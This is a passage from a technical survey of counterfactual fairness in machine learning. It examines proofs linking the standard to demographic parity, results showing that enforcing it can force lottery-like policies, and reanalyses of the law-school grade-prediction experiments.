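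Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlates with sex in the photographs but, they argue, is not caused by a beard or a jawline. A classifier that can no longer rely on sex relies more on hair length. Editing only hair length changed 15.27% of the ordinary classifier's answers and 20.37% of the retrained one's. A third classifier, which they trained to depend less on both, had a group gap of 13.23 points and changed its answer on 4.44% of the pairs. The argument works if "sex" means visible bodily traits. If it means a social category, norms about hair make hair length a descendant of sex, and the edited photographs are not the right counterfactuals.

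### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two standards are equivalent across a whole population. They prove one theorem for each direction.

Their proof that counterfactual fairness gives demographic parity starts from the 2017 definition, which holds for each record x in group a:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | x, a).

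Averaging over all the records in group a, weighted by how common each one is, gives

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | A = a).

The next step drops the condition A = a from both sides:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y).

This step is valid if the background variables U are independent of A. The left side is then the rate at which group a actually receives prediction y, and the right side is the rate for group a′. The two rates are equal, which is demographic parity.

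In the lending example, U includes region, which is not independent of A. Among members of group 1, the chance of acceptance is 0.3 whichever value A takes, so the averaged equation holds. If the groups are the same size, dropping the condition changes both sides to 0.5, which is not the acceptance rate of either group. The final equation is still true, but it no longer describes how often the lender accepts each group.

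Rosenblatt and Witter defend the independence assumption by pointing out that the definition allows no arrows into U, and that no causal model they know of has arrows into A. They also argue that U represents what is within a person's control, and that a person's worthiness should not depend on race. Neither argument deals with region. A shared history can make two things correlated without an arrow from one to the other, and the 2017 definition does not limit U to things people control. The assumption can also fail in practice. In Rosenblatt and Witter's own law-school experiments, the error terms from one of the 2017 methods were correlated with race and sex, and the resulting predictor did not satisfy parity.

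Fawkes and colleagues had proved a similar result a few months earlier, with a more exact condition. They assumed that ignorability, the condition that a randomised trial guarantees, holds in the general population. Under that assumption, all predictors that are counterfactually fair in the true causal model satisfy parity in a dataset if and only if ignorability also holds among the people in the dataset.

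The invented example of disabled law-school applicants shows what can happen when it does not. A predictor that correctly recovered what everyone would have scored without the disability would be counterfactually fair and would rate the disabled applicants 5 points higher on average. Here, equal average ratings would suggest that the causal model was wrong.

### From parity to counterfactual fairness

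The other theorem is that any predictor with demographic parity can be "trivially modified" to be counterfactually fair. The proof starts with a predictor that satisfies parity and treats its output, u, as the person's background variable. The new predictor then outputs u. Parity makes u independent of A, as a background variable should be. Changing A in the new model doesn't affect u, so the prediction stays the same.

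The modified predictor gives everyone the same prediction as before, and only the causal model has changed. Suppose a college satisfies parity by admitting the top 20% of its male applicants by grades and 20% of its female applicants by lottery. The construction treats "would be admitted" as a trait that each applicant would keep if their sex were different. But under the college's rules, a man who was certain to get in would have had only a 20% chance as a woman.

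Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that Nilforoshan and colleagues had already shown that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed, and say that their own theorem applies when people may build a causal model of their choice. The theorem is correct on those terms, but it is hard to see how it supports their claim that parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent, because counterfactual fairness is a demanding standard only if the causal model is supposed to describe the world.

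Silva makes this objection more strongly, calling the proof circular and saying that it treats a mathematical construct as a real cause. Silva's counterexample is the standardized score from the previous section, which always satisfies parity but is counterfactually fair only if a person's scores in the two groups are perfectly correlated. In the two-world coin example, too, the predictor satisfies parity in both worlds but is counterfactually fair in only one.

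With strong enough assumptions, parity can lead to counterfactual fairness. Silva considers the equation from the insurance example, X = A + U, with U independent of A, and a predictor of the form

Ŷ = bA + cX = (b + c)A + cU.

Parity requires A to drop out, so b = −c and Ŷ = c(X − A), which is counterfactually fair. Parity leads to counterfactual fairness here because the equation gives each person the same U in both groups and the predictor is linear. If U is symmetric around zero, a nonlinear predictor that outputs U for one group and −U for the other gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, but changing a person's group reverses the sign of their prediction.

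The simple algorithms that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend also depend on a hidden assumption of this kind. These algorithms find a person's rank within their own group and assign the prediction that has the same rank in the whole population, which produces parity by design. The predictions are counterfactually fair if everyone would have had the same rank in the other group. This is the monotonicity assumption, which cannot be tested with data.

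So counterfactual fairness implies parity if U is independent of A among the people in question and the standard blocks every causal path. The path-specific versions do not guarantee parity, as Berkeley's unequal admission rates illustrate. Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness without further assumptions that determine what would have happened to each person.

The implication from counterfactual fairness to parity gives auditors a simple test. If U is independent of A, a predictor that violates parity cannot be counterfactually fair. If an auditor has not established that independence, acceptance rates of 70% and 30% for two groups show only that either the predictor is not counterfactually fair or some background factor is correlated with group.

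### When the data themselves are biased

Anthis and Veitch ask more broadly whether counterfactual fairness corresponds to different group standards in different circumstances. They assume that nothing in the model causes A or shares a cause with it, and that the association between A and the outcome Y is "purely spurious". The second assumption means that once A is known, the only information about Y in a person's record is in W, the part that A does not affect. A counterfactually fair predictor depends only on W.

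They then consider three ways in which A and Y can become associated:

- **Measurement error.** W affects the true outcome, but A affects whether anyone records it. Police may be more likely to discover crimes committed by one group.
- **Selection on the outcome.** Both Y and A affect who enters the dataset. People with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are richer people.
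- **Selection on predictors.** Both W and A affect who enters the dataset. A bank may have records only for people who chose to apply, and that choice may depend on their finances and their group.

Counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity under measurement error, with equalized odds under selection on the outcome, and with calibration under selection on predictors.

Some invented numbers show why. In the crime case, half of each group reoffends and W identifies them perfectly, but the police record only half of the offenses in group 0 and all of those in group 1. In the disease case, half of each group is ill, and W is a marker found in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. The dataset contains everyone in group 0, but only the ill and a quarter of the healthy in group 1. In the loan case, W is whether a person has a high income, as half of each group does. Of people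 with high incomes, 80% repay, compared with 40% of the rest. The dataset contains everyone in group 0, but only those with high incomes and a quarter of the rest in group 1. The predictor flags likely offenders in the crime case, people with the marker in the disease case, and people with high incomes in the loan case. Each cell gives the figure for group 0 and then for group 1.

| Case | Flagged | Flagged, among those with the recorded outcome | Flagged, among those without it | Recorded outcome, among those flagged |
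|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime (measurement error) | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 33%, 0% | 50%, 100% |
| Disease (selection on the outcome) | 50%, 68% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 94% |
| Loans (selection on predictors) | 50%, 80% | 67%, 89% | 25%, 57% | 80%, 80% |

In every row, the predictor uses only W and is counterfactually fair. The crime predictor satisfies parity, but anyone who judged it by its false alarms, as ProPublica judged COMPAS, would call it biased against group 0. The people counted as false alarms are offenders whom the police missed. The disease predictor satisfies only equalized odds. The loan predictor satisfies only calibration, since in both groups 40% of the people it does not flag would repay.

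Anthis and Veitch tested the correspondence on census records, adding a simulated protected attribute and each of the three biases in turn. The gap between groups on the matching parity measure was never more than 0.004, while the gaps on the other measures ranged from about 0.08 to 0.82. Because they created the biases themselves, the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real datasets fit any of the three patterns.

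Many datasets will not meet these assumptions. The assumption of a purely spurious association excludes the 2017 paper's example of prejudiced employers and loan defaults, because A affects employment and employment predicts Y. Counterfactual fairness was designed for this sort of case. A dataset can also have several biases at once. By the theorem behind the correspondence, data with both measurement error and selection on predictors match none of the three group standards.

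Anthis and Veitch suggest using the correspondence in reverse, enforcing the matching group standard to achieve counterfactual fairness. This is riskier because it relies on faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations. That may be reasonable for data that arise naturally, but a developer who trains a model to satisfy parity may be creating such a cancellation on purpose. The college with the lottery satisfied parity without being counterfactually fair. Silva mentions Anthis and Veitch's paper as one that readers should check for such gaps.

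### Parity within levels of ability

A more recent result replaces overall parity with parity among people who are alike in some underlying respect. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, use the example of predicting students' grades. A student's ability, V, and sex, A, both influence coursework, X, along with random disturbances such as a distracting neighbor. They prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when

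P(Ŷ = y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | V = v, A = a′)

for every level of ability v. In words, boys and girls of equal ability must receive the same distribution of predictions.

The proof assumes that V is independent of A and that a known formula recovers V exactly from X and A. To find a girl's counterfactual, one works out her ability, changes her sex, and draws new coursework from the distribution for boys of that ability. Her possible predictions as a boy are therefore those that real boys of her ability receive, so comparing her with her counterfactual amounts to comparing her with those boys.

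This is stricter than overall parity, because gaps between the groups at different levels of ability can cancel out. Generali Lince and colleagues simulate an extreme case in which X rises with V in one group and falls with V in the other. A method that enforces overall parity matches people by their rank on X, so it treats the most able members of one group like the least able members of the other. It removed the overall gap but left a quarter of the original violation of counterfactual fairness. Their method removed both, with about 18% more error.

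The result changes the counterfactual, so the previous section's proofs that counterfactuals are unidentifiable still stand. The usual three-step calculation carries a person's own luck over into the other world, whereas this one draws new luck. If the background variable in the coin example counted as luck, the predictor would pass in both worlds, including the one in which changing a person's group always reversed their result. Generali Lince and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that chance disturbances to a student should not carry over into the comparison. That is plausible for a distracting neighbor, but less so for a lasting trait that the modeler did not measure and so treats as noise. They also warn that bias can remain if the estimate of ability is poor or still depends on the protected attribute.

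The lending rule also satisfies parity within levels if region plays the role of V, since the lender accepts everyone in R and nobody elsewhere, whatever their group. The overall gap remains because region, unlike V in the theorem, is correlated with group.

### Whether the remaining gap is an injustice

Suppose the lender's rule is reasonably accurate, and in both groups 80% of applicants from R can repay, compared with 40% of those from elsewhere. One view is that the gap between approval rates of 70% and 30% is then not unjust, because no rejected applicant would have got the loan as a member of the other group. Equalizing the rates at 50% while still using region could mean rejecting 20 of every 70 applicants from R in group 0 and accepting 20 of every 70 from elsewhere in group 1. Neighbors with the same chance of repaying would then get different decisions because of their group.

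Parity can also fail the people it is meant to help. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a university could equalize its admission rates by admitting only the women who had faced the fewest barriers. Silva would separate predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness limits the information a prediction may use, and an institution that also wants a certain mix of students or borrowers can pursue that mix when deciding how to use the predictions.

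The case for calling the gap unjust depends on how it arose. If the ancestors of group 0 went to R because they liked the farmland, the rejected applicants in group 1 may have little to complain about. If the law once barred group 1 from buying homes there, the lender is turning them down because discrimination kept their families out of R. The records and the arrows between the variables that the lender uses could be identical in both cases, and counterfactual fairness would approve the rule either way.

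Kusner and colleagues could reply that the race of a person's ancestors should be protected as well. Region would then be a descendant of a protected attribute, and the rule would be counterfactually unfair. But it is unclear how far back to go. Fawkes and colleagues note that the race of a child's parents is correlated with the same social conditions one generation earlier. If the list went back far enough that nothing left over was correlated with it, Rosenblatt and Witter's first proof would apply and counterfactual fairness would rule out the gap entirely. People who disagree about the gap are therefore partly disagreeing about how much history to include in A.

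Where people were excluded in the past, the second case seems stronger to the extent that their descendants can inherit a claim to redress along with a disadvantage. Even then, the lender didn't necessarily wrong them, and shouldn't necessarily bear the cost of riskier loans alone. Silva suggests that governments or charities could provide funds, or that banks could receive tax incentives, so that applicants whose chances are worse for reasons outside their control don't carry the whole risk of failure.

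## Proofs about the consequences of enforcing the standard

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that enforcing counterfactual fairness can harm the group it is meant to protect. This is a stronger charge than the one against the lending rule, which left a gap between groups, though nobody showed that it made either group worse off than some other rule would. They return to the example of the college that sees only each applicant's race and test score, and add the assumption that better-prepared students are more likely to graduate.

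### Policies that nobody would choose

The college has places for a fixed share of applicants. An admissions policy gives each type of applicant a chance of admission between 0 and 1, and the value of admitting someone with record x is

u(x) = P(would graduate if admitted | x) + λ · 1(x is in the target group).

The last term is 1 for members of an underrepresented target group and 0 for everyone else, and λ ≥ 0 expresses how much someone cares about diversity. Suppose an applicant from the target group has a 60% chance of graduating and an applicant from the other group has an 80% chance. Someone with λ = 0 would admit the second applicant, but someone with λ = 1/4 would value the two at 0.85 and 0.80 and admit the first.

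One policy strongly Pareto dominates another if it fits within the available places and has a higher total value for every λ. Here that means it produces more graduates and admits at least as many students from the target group. People with different values of λ rank applicants within a group the same way, so they would all object to a policy that rejected a promising applicant and admitted a weaker one from the same group. A policy can therefore avoid being dominated only if it sets one cutoff per group and admits the applicants above it.

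Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every population, any counterfactually fair policy has an alternative that strongly dominates it. The same holds for path-specific fairness. The reason is that a counterfactually fair policy must also be fair on average within every class of applicants, such as high scorers or middling scorers. Each class adds a condition, but a college with two groups has only two cutoffs to adjust. Those cutoffs can meet all the conditions only by coincidence, and after a slight change in the population they would no longer do so.

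"Almost every" has a technical meaning. If there are finitely many kinds of applicant, a population is a list of probabilities, one for each kind, that add up to 1. A property holds for almost every population if the exceptions have zero volume in the set of all such lists, just as a single point has zero area on a dartboard. The proof uses a generalisation of this idea, called prevalence, that also works for continuous scores.

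The theorem is less sweeping than it sounds. It gives no size for the loss, so the better policy might be better by only a few graduates. It also assumes that the values of a person's actual and counterfactual records have a joint density, so neither value fixes the other. This excludes additive models such as X = A + U. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not limited to causal standards.

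The theorem also depends on which preferences it considers. The family of preferences excludes those of people who value fair treatment for its own sake, such as someone who thinks that race should not influence admission even if that means fewer graduates. It also ignores how much admission improves an applicant's chance of graduating. In the equations that Nilforoshan and colleagues use for their simulation, a moderately prepared applicant graduates with probability 50% if the college admits them and 38% if it does not, while a very well-prepared applicant graduates with probability 88% if admitted and 82% if not. Admission helps the first applicant more, but u(x) is higher for the second. Someone who cared most about the benefit to applicants would want a different policy, though probably not the one that counterfactual fairness requires.

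### How fairness can require a lottery

In some settings, the standard rules out every policy except admitting all applicants with the same probability. An invented example with two groups and two possible scores shows why. Suppose that people would often, but not always, have had the same score in the other group:

| Applicant | Would have scored high in the other group | Would have scored low in the other group |
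|---|---|---|
| Group 1, high score | 90% | 10% |
| Group 1, low score | 30% | 70% |
| Group 0, high score | 75% | 25% |
| Group 0, low score | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Take the type of applicant with the highest chance of admission, and suppose it is the high scorers in group 1, with chance p. Counterfactual fairness requires

p = 0.9 × (chance for group 0, high) + 0.1 × (chance for group 0, low).

Neither chance on the right can exceed p, because p is the highest, so their average can equal p only if both equal p. The low scorers in group 1 must then have a chance of 0.3p + 0.7p, which is p. All four types therefore have the same chance, and the argument works from any other starting point.

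Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this for any college whose applicants can have only finitely many possible records, and extend it to continuous scores under further conditions. The main requirement is that each person's counterfactual record has a positive probability of being any record found in the other group. If the records also include something that race does not affect, the policy may depend only on that. For instance, if the college added age to its records, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

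Fawkes and Evans (2023) reach much the same conclusion with a different proof in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. They show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function of the records stays the same when A changes only if it uses only non-descendants of A. If every input is a descendant of A, the function must be constant. Kusner and colleagues had proved that using only non-descendants is enough for counterfactual fairness. These results add that, outside special cases, it is also necessary for a model that predicts from the records.

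The 2017 lemma also allows any function of the background variables, but a college cannot observe ability or luck. It has to infer them from the score, and unless the score and race together reveal exactly what it needs, its estimate will vary with things that would have been different had the applicant been in the other group.

### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, for a college with room for half. Members of the target group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation and scores. With λ = 1/4, the best counterfactually fair policy was to admit every applicant with probability one half, regardless of race or score.

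The college could easily do better by its own measure. If it took the higher-scoring half of each group, it would admit as many people from the target group as the lottery does, and more students would graduate. Moving a few places from the other group to the target group could then raise both totals above the lottery's.

Whether the lottery hurts the target group depends on the comparison. A college that cared only about graduation would admit less than half of the group, because its members are less prepared on average, so the lottery gives the group more places than that college would. The lottery most clearly harms the well-prepared members of the target group who lose their places to less prepared members of the same group.

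### The exception

The lottery disappears if changing race shifts everyone's score by the same constant. If members of the target group would all have scored c points higher in the other group, the college can set that group's cutoff c points lower, and nobody's decision would change with their race. The equations used earlier for this college have this form, with a shift of 4 points.

The simulated college differs from that one because of a single term. Its test score is

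T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E·M + 7U,

where E is opportunity, M is preparation and U is noise. A member of the target group would have had one more unit of each in the other group, and so would have scored 9 + E + M points higher. This gain varies from person to person, and the college cannot see E or M. Without the product E·M, the gain would be 8 points for everyone, and the college could rank applicants after adding 8 points to the target group's scores.

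Nilforoshan and colleagues think that constant shifts are "the exception rather than the rule", since race probably affects test scores in complicated ways. This seems right, because a shift cannot add the same number of points to everybody's score on a test with a maximum, and coaching or biased questions will not affect all students equally. Researchers still often assume constant shifts, because this makes counterfactual records easy to compute. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes them for every covariate and cites two other recent papers with similar assumptions.

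But the exception covers more than constant shifts. It holds whenever everyone would keep their rank if their group were changed, which is the monotonicity assumption. In Silva's example, each person has two normally distributed scores, one for each group they could belong to, with correlation ρ between them. Admitting the top half of each group is counterfactually fair if ρ = 1, but if ρ = 0.99, only a lottery is. Data cannot test the monotonicity assumption, so a college could not tell from data which case it is in.

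The switch from a ranking to a lottery also depends on requiring exact equality. If ρ = 0.99 and the college admits the top half of each group, only about 4.5% of people would have received a different decision had they belonged to the other group. A college that tolerated small violations could therefore keep its ranking. This makes the lottery result a strong objection to exact counterfactual fairness, but a much weaker one to the approximate versions that developers would use in practice.

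### Predictions and decisions

Silva replies to results about Pareto dominance that the standard was never meant to guarantee Pareto optimality, since it constrains predictions and not decisions. For example, a college might use a counterfactually fair model to predict each applicant's first-year average, then make offers by a fixed rule that also guarantees a minimum intake from a particular background. Silva writes that anyone who expects the standard alone to deliver Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it", though he concedes that the abstract of the 2017 paper used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably.

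Silva's division of labor is a reasonable answer to the dominance theorem, which concerns decisions made under the constraint. If only the prediction has to satisfy the standard, the college can choose its cutoffs with diversity in mind. But this does not answer the lottery argument, which also works when it averages predictions instead of chances of admission. The applicant with the highest prediction must have the same prediction as everyone they might have been, and repeating this step gives every applicant that prediction. Identical predictions give the college no information to combine with its other aims. To avoid this result, the division of labor needs either a causal model in which the records reveal the background variables or some tolerance for error.

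Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest dropping the constraint and choosing the policy with the best expected results, with any preference for diversity included in the measure of value. This still requires causal reasoning, but about the effects of admission rather than the effects of race. Someone must also choose λ, the weight given to diversity, which may be as contentious as choosing which causal paths are fair.

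### Accuracy at predicting what

A lower accuracy score is a drawback only if the data record the outcome that matters. Anthis and Veitch prove that a counterfactually fair predictor can be the most accurate one possible in an unbiased population, even though it scores lower on the biased training data.

The earlier disease example shows how. The marker is equally informative in both groups, but the records leave out three quarters of the healthy people in group 1. For people in group 1, a predictor that uses both group and marker estimates a 94% chance of illness with the marker and 50% without it. The true figures are 80% and 20%. If the groups are the same size, a predictor that uses the marker alone gives 86% and 29%, which is much closer for group 1 but slightly worse for group 0. It still overestimates because 62% of the people in the records are ill, compared with 50% of the population.

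The theorem assumes that this last error is absent. Under that assumption, the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest error on the training data also has the lowest error of any predictor in the unbiased population, in either of two situations. In one, the outcome affects who enters the data but is equally common in the data and the population. In the other, the predictors affect who enters the data. Anthis and Veitch give no such guarantee for measurement error, because a model trained on wrongly recorded outcomes may learn the wrong thing however fair it is.

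Their census experiment with three artificial biases also measured accuracy:

| Bias | Ordinary model, biased data | Fair model, biased data | Ordinary model, unbiased data | Fair model, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

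With measurement error, the fair model was the better one, but someone who looked only at the biased data would think that fairness lowered accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. The fair model's accuracy was still well below the 86.7% of a model trained on unbiased data.

The reply does not apply to the simulated college, because the theorem assumes that the association between A and the outcome is purely spurious, so that A does not affect the outcome. In the college, race affects who graduates, through opportunities and preparation. The failures to graduate under the lottery are real, not errors in the records. The same problem arises wherever discrimination changes people's lives and not just the data about them.

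### An applicant who will face prejudice

Silva raises a hard case of this kind against his own standard. A business owner applies for a loan. Local customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group, so the business is more likely to fail than an identical one with a different owner.

Suppose the owner has a 65% chance of repaying, but would have an 80% chance without the prejudice, and the bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance is at least 75%. An accurate model rejects the owner. A counterfactually fair model has to give the same prediction, say 78%, whatever the owner's background, so the bank approves the loan. Because the prejudice is still there, 35 of every 100 such owners will default, compared with 20 if it were gone.

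Approval gives the owner a 65% chance of success, which rejection would have ruled out, and a 35% chance of ending up in debt. Owners may reasonably want to take that risk, and they usually know more than the bank about their alternatives. But they can judge the risk only if somebody tells them the real odds. A bank that gave them the 78% figure as advice would mislead them. A prediction that is a fair basis for approving a loan can therefore be a poor basis for the owner's decision to accept it.

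Silva rejects what he calls the fatalist view, that the higher risk should decide who gets a loan, and considers two compromises. A bank could accept disadvantaged applicants who fall just below the usual threshold, but it would be hard to decide how far below. Or it could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and then rank everyone else by a counterfactually fair score. The second seems more practical, but the screening step is not counterfactually fair, because someone it screens out as a result of other people's prejudice might have passed with a different background.

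### Equal actions and equal outcomes

Bian and colleagues distinguish action fairness, which concerns what an institution does to people, from outcome fairness, which concerns what happens to them as a result. The two can differ. For example, a job-training program might admit two groups equally, yet members of one group might drop out more often because they lack transport or have relatives to look after. An insurer might charge two customers the same premium but pay their claims at different rates.

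Action fairness and outcome fairness both have counterfactual versions. In one example, a woman named Nancy has a test score of 59 and would have scored 50 as a man. Admission is action-fair to her if her chance of getting in would be the same if she were a man. It is outcome-fair if her chance of graduating with honors would be the same. The 2017 standard, applied to decisions, requires only action fairness.

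Bian and colleagues also work out when one policy can achieve both. Let π be the chance that the institution takes some action, such as approving a loan. Let G₁ be the difference that group makes to the person's expected outcome if it takes the action, and G₀ the difference if it does not. Action fairness requires the same π in both groups, and outcome fairness then requires

πG₁ + (1 − π)G₀ = 0.

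Unless the differences G₁ and G₀ are both zero, this has at most one solution, and it has one only if they have opposite signs or one of them is zero. A solution therefore exists only if the group that does worse with the action does not also do worse without it.

If the outcome is the chance of running a successful business, G₁ for the business owner is −15 percentage points. If nobody can start a business without a loan, G₀ is zero and the only solution is π = 0, so the bank can treat both groups equally and give them equal outcomes only by lending to nobody. If it gave up equal treatment, it could equalize the outcomes by approving every owner who faces prejudice and 81% of the others, but it would then be turning down good applicants to match a disadvantage they did not cause. If owners who face prejudice also do worse without a loan, perhaps because employers discriminate too, no policy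 can both treat the groups equally and give them equal outcomes.

Where perfect fairness is impossible, Bian and colleagues look for policies where one kind of unfairness cannot be reduced without increasing the other, and choose the one with the highest value. They tested this method on Belgian car insurance records and on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship program, with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives their results for the counterfactual versions. Unfairness is measured as an average squared difference, and lower is better. Value is the insurer's estimated return for the insurance data, and the estimated share of applicants who go on to work in startups for the entrepreneurship data.

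| Data | What the policy constrains | Value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Nothing | −9.38 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| Insurance | Actions | −10.40 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Insurance | Outcomes | −10.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Insurance | Both | −10.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Training | Nothing | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Training | Actions | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Training | Outcomes | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
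| Training | Both | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In the insurance data, equal actions left almost half of the outcome unfairness. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bian and colleagues generated the premiums, which were missing from the records, with a formula that charged the two sexes differently. In the training data, equal actions removed most of the outcome unfairness, but they also cut the share of applicants who went on to work in startups from 23% to 16%. So equal treatment sometimes brings outcomes closer together, and how much closer depends on what happens to people afterwards.

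Silva wants society to share the cost of failure because a bank has little control over what happens afterwards. If the bank loses $6,000 on each default, the 15 extra defaults among 100 owners cost it $90,000, or $900 per loan. If the bank rejects these owners, they lose the chance to start a business because of their customers' prejudice. If it approves them without support, it shares the cost with the owners who fail. A public guarantee of $900 per loan would move the bank's share to taxpayers, who are arguably more responsible for prejudice in their community than the bank or the owner is. But the guarantee would not help the 15 owners left with a failed business and a debt unless it also forgave part of what they owe. Silva similarly suggests that students whom a demanding university admits despite poor odds of success should be able to transfer quickly to a program that suits their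 circumstances better, so that they lose less time and money if they fail.

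## Experiments on datasets under different causal models

Anthis and Veitch note that nobody can directly observe counterfactuals in real data, so most researchers who test counterfactual fairness on such data compute them from an assumed causal model. These experiments can measure how much accuracy a predictor loses by meeting the standard, and they can sometimes show that the assumed causal model is wrong, but they cannot show that it is right.

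### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues trained their predictors of first-year law-school grades on 80% of the 21,790 students and tested them on the rest. One of their causal models contains a hidden variable called knowledge, K, which has the same distribution in every group. College grades follow the equation

college grade = b + wK + (effect of race) + (effect of sex) + noise,

and K affects test scores and first-year grades in a similar way. Software estimates which values of K fit a student's records, and a regression then predicts the first-year grade from K alone. The additive model has no K, and its predictor uses what is left of the scores after subtracting the effects of race and sex.

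The knowledge predictor's error was 6% higher than that of an ordinary model using every input, and the additive predictor's was 5% higher. These increases are small, but Silva points out that these records are a noisy indicator of first-year grades, so even the ordinary model was not very accurate to begin with.

To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the knowledge model was true. They fitted it to the real records, generated artificial students from it, and generated the same students again with a different race or sex. They tested two ordinary models, one that used race and sex as inputs and one that didn't. Both models' predictions shifted when race changed, though less for the model without those inputs. The predictions hardly shifted when sex changed, because sex had almost no effect on scores in the fitted knowledge model.

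Kusner and colleagues did not run this check on their own two predictors. The knowledge predictor would have passed by design, since the model keeps K fixed when race changes. The additive predictor might have failed, because race multiplies a student's expected test score in the knowledge model instead of adding to it. Subtracting the same number of points from everyone would therefore not remove the effect of race exactly.

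The check also compared distributions of predictions, which can stay the same while individual predictions change, as in world two of the coin example.

### The rerun

Rosenblatt and Witter repeated the experiment and used the Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the predictions had the same distribution in four groups defined by race and sex. The test ranks everyone's predictions and compares the average rank in each group. Its statistic, H, is the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups, multiplied by one less than the number of people. The p-value is the probability of an H at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not differ.

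| Predictor | Error, 2017 | Error, rerun | H | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.873 | 0.881 | 829 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 | 0.933 | 221 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Knowledge | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.346 | 0.951 |
| Additive | 0.918 | 0.908 | 69.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rank within own group | not tested | 0.921 | 0.035 | 0.998 |

The additive predictor is fair according to its own causal model, but it clearly failed the test. The knowledge predictor passed. Rosenblatt and Witter describe each p-value as the probability that the groups are alike, which is a common mistake. A value of 0.951 means only that the test found no difference. The test can also miss differences between groups whose typical ranks are the same.

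The additive predictor's failure was smaller than its p-value suggests. Its H is about a twelfth of the ordinary model's, so by this measure it removed most of the difference between the groups. With thousands of students, even a small remaining difference is very unlikely to be chance. A plausible reason for the remaining difference is that subtracting group averages equalizes the mean of the leftover scores across groups, but not their spread or skew.

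This result is evidence against the additive model, which implies that the leftover scores are independent of race and sex. The records contradict this strongly for the leftover test scores (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁸) and more weakly for the leftover college grades (p = 0.013). So the additive model is wrong about these students, either because its equations have the wrong form or because some hidden factor is correlated with race or sex. The knowledge model passed the same test, but both worlds in the coin example would pass it too.

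Silva objects that if a predictor's causal model is misspecified, it is "meaningless" to say that the predictor satisfies counterfactual fairness but lacks parity. On this view, Rosenblatt and Witter found a fault in a model of law-school students, not in the definition of counterfactual fairness. Silva adds that this is why the 2017 study measured fairness only on simulated data. Silva also objects that the rerun used the predictor that leaves out race and sex as its "Level 1" method, which was supposed to use only non-descendants of race and sex.

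This successfully defends the definition, but it is less helpful to a law school that wants to use the definition, because the school can apply it only through a causal model. Kusner and colleagues said the additive predictor was counterfactually fair, depending on the model's assumptions. A school that followed their method would also have called its predictor counterfactually fair, and the predictor would have had the same fault.

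### Different rankings of the same students

Rosenblatt and Witter also picked 40 Black men at random from the data and compared how the predictors ranked them. The knowledge and additive predictors put them in very different orders. The methods that match ranks within groups necessarily kept the ordinary model's order. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a fair predictor should preserve this order, because people in the same group faced the same unfair conditions, and whoever did better under those conditions should do better without them.

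Silva replies that we should expect unstable rankings when data are noisy and predictors use different information. To show this, he ranked samples of 40 Black students by their actual first-year grades and by the ordinary model's predictions. These two rankings also agreed poorly, although neither involved counterfactual fairness. There is little reason to preserve the ordinary model's ranking if it predicts students' actual performance so poorly.

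Silva's reply explains why the two predictors disagree, and their disagreement does not prove that either is unfair. If race affects neither motivation nor memory, a predictor based on either one is counterfactually fair, and the two will rank people differently. But if a school has ten places for these 40 men, the choice between two supposedly fair predictors could decide who gets in, and counterfactual fairness gives no reason for choosing one over the other. The assumption that everyone in a group faced the same conditions is also doubtful, since some Black students will have gone to much better schools than others.

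### Approximate fairness in several models

If nobody knows which causal model is right, a developer can try to satisfy several. In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Russell, Kusner and colleagues relax the standard to make this possible. A predictor f is approximately fair to a person with record x in group a if

P(|f(X_a, a) − f(X_a′, a′)| ≤ ε | x, a) ≥ 1 − δ,

where X_a and X_a′ are the person's records in the two groups. In words, changing the person's group must change the prediction by no more than ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The training procedure adds a penalty whenever a change exceeds ε in any of the models. Russell and colleagues then look for the smallest penalty weight at which the condition holds for 95% of people in every model.

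They first applied this to the knowledge and additive models of the law-school data, with race as the protected attribute. The error rose steadily as they reduced ε, so a developer could choose how much accuracy to give up. They then predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data, using two causal models that differ in some of their arrows. Even with a small δ, their classifiers were clearly more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer, and they approached the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier as ε grew.

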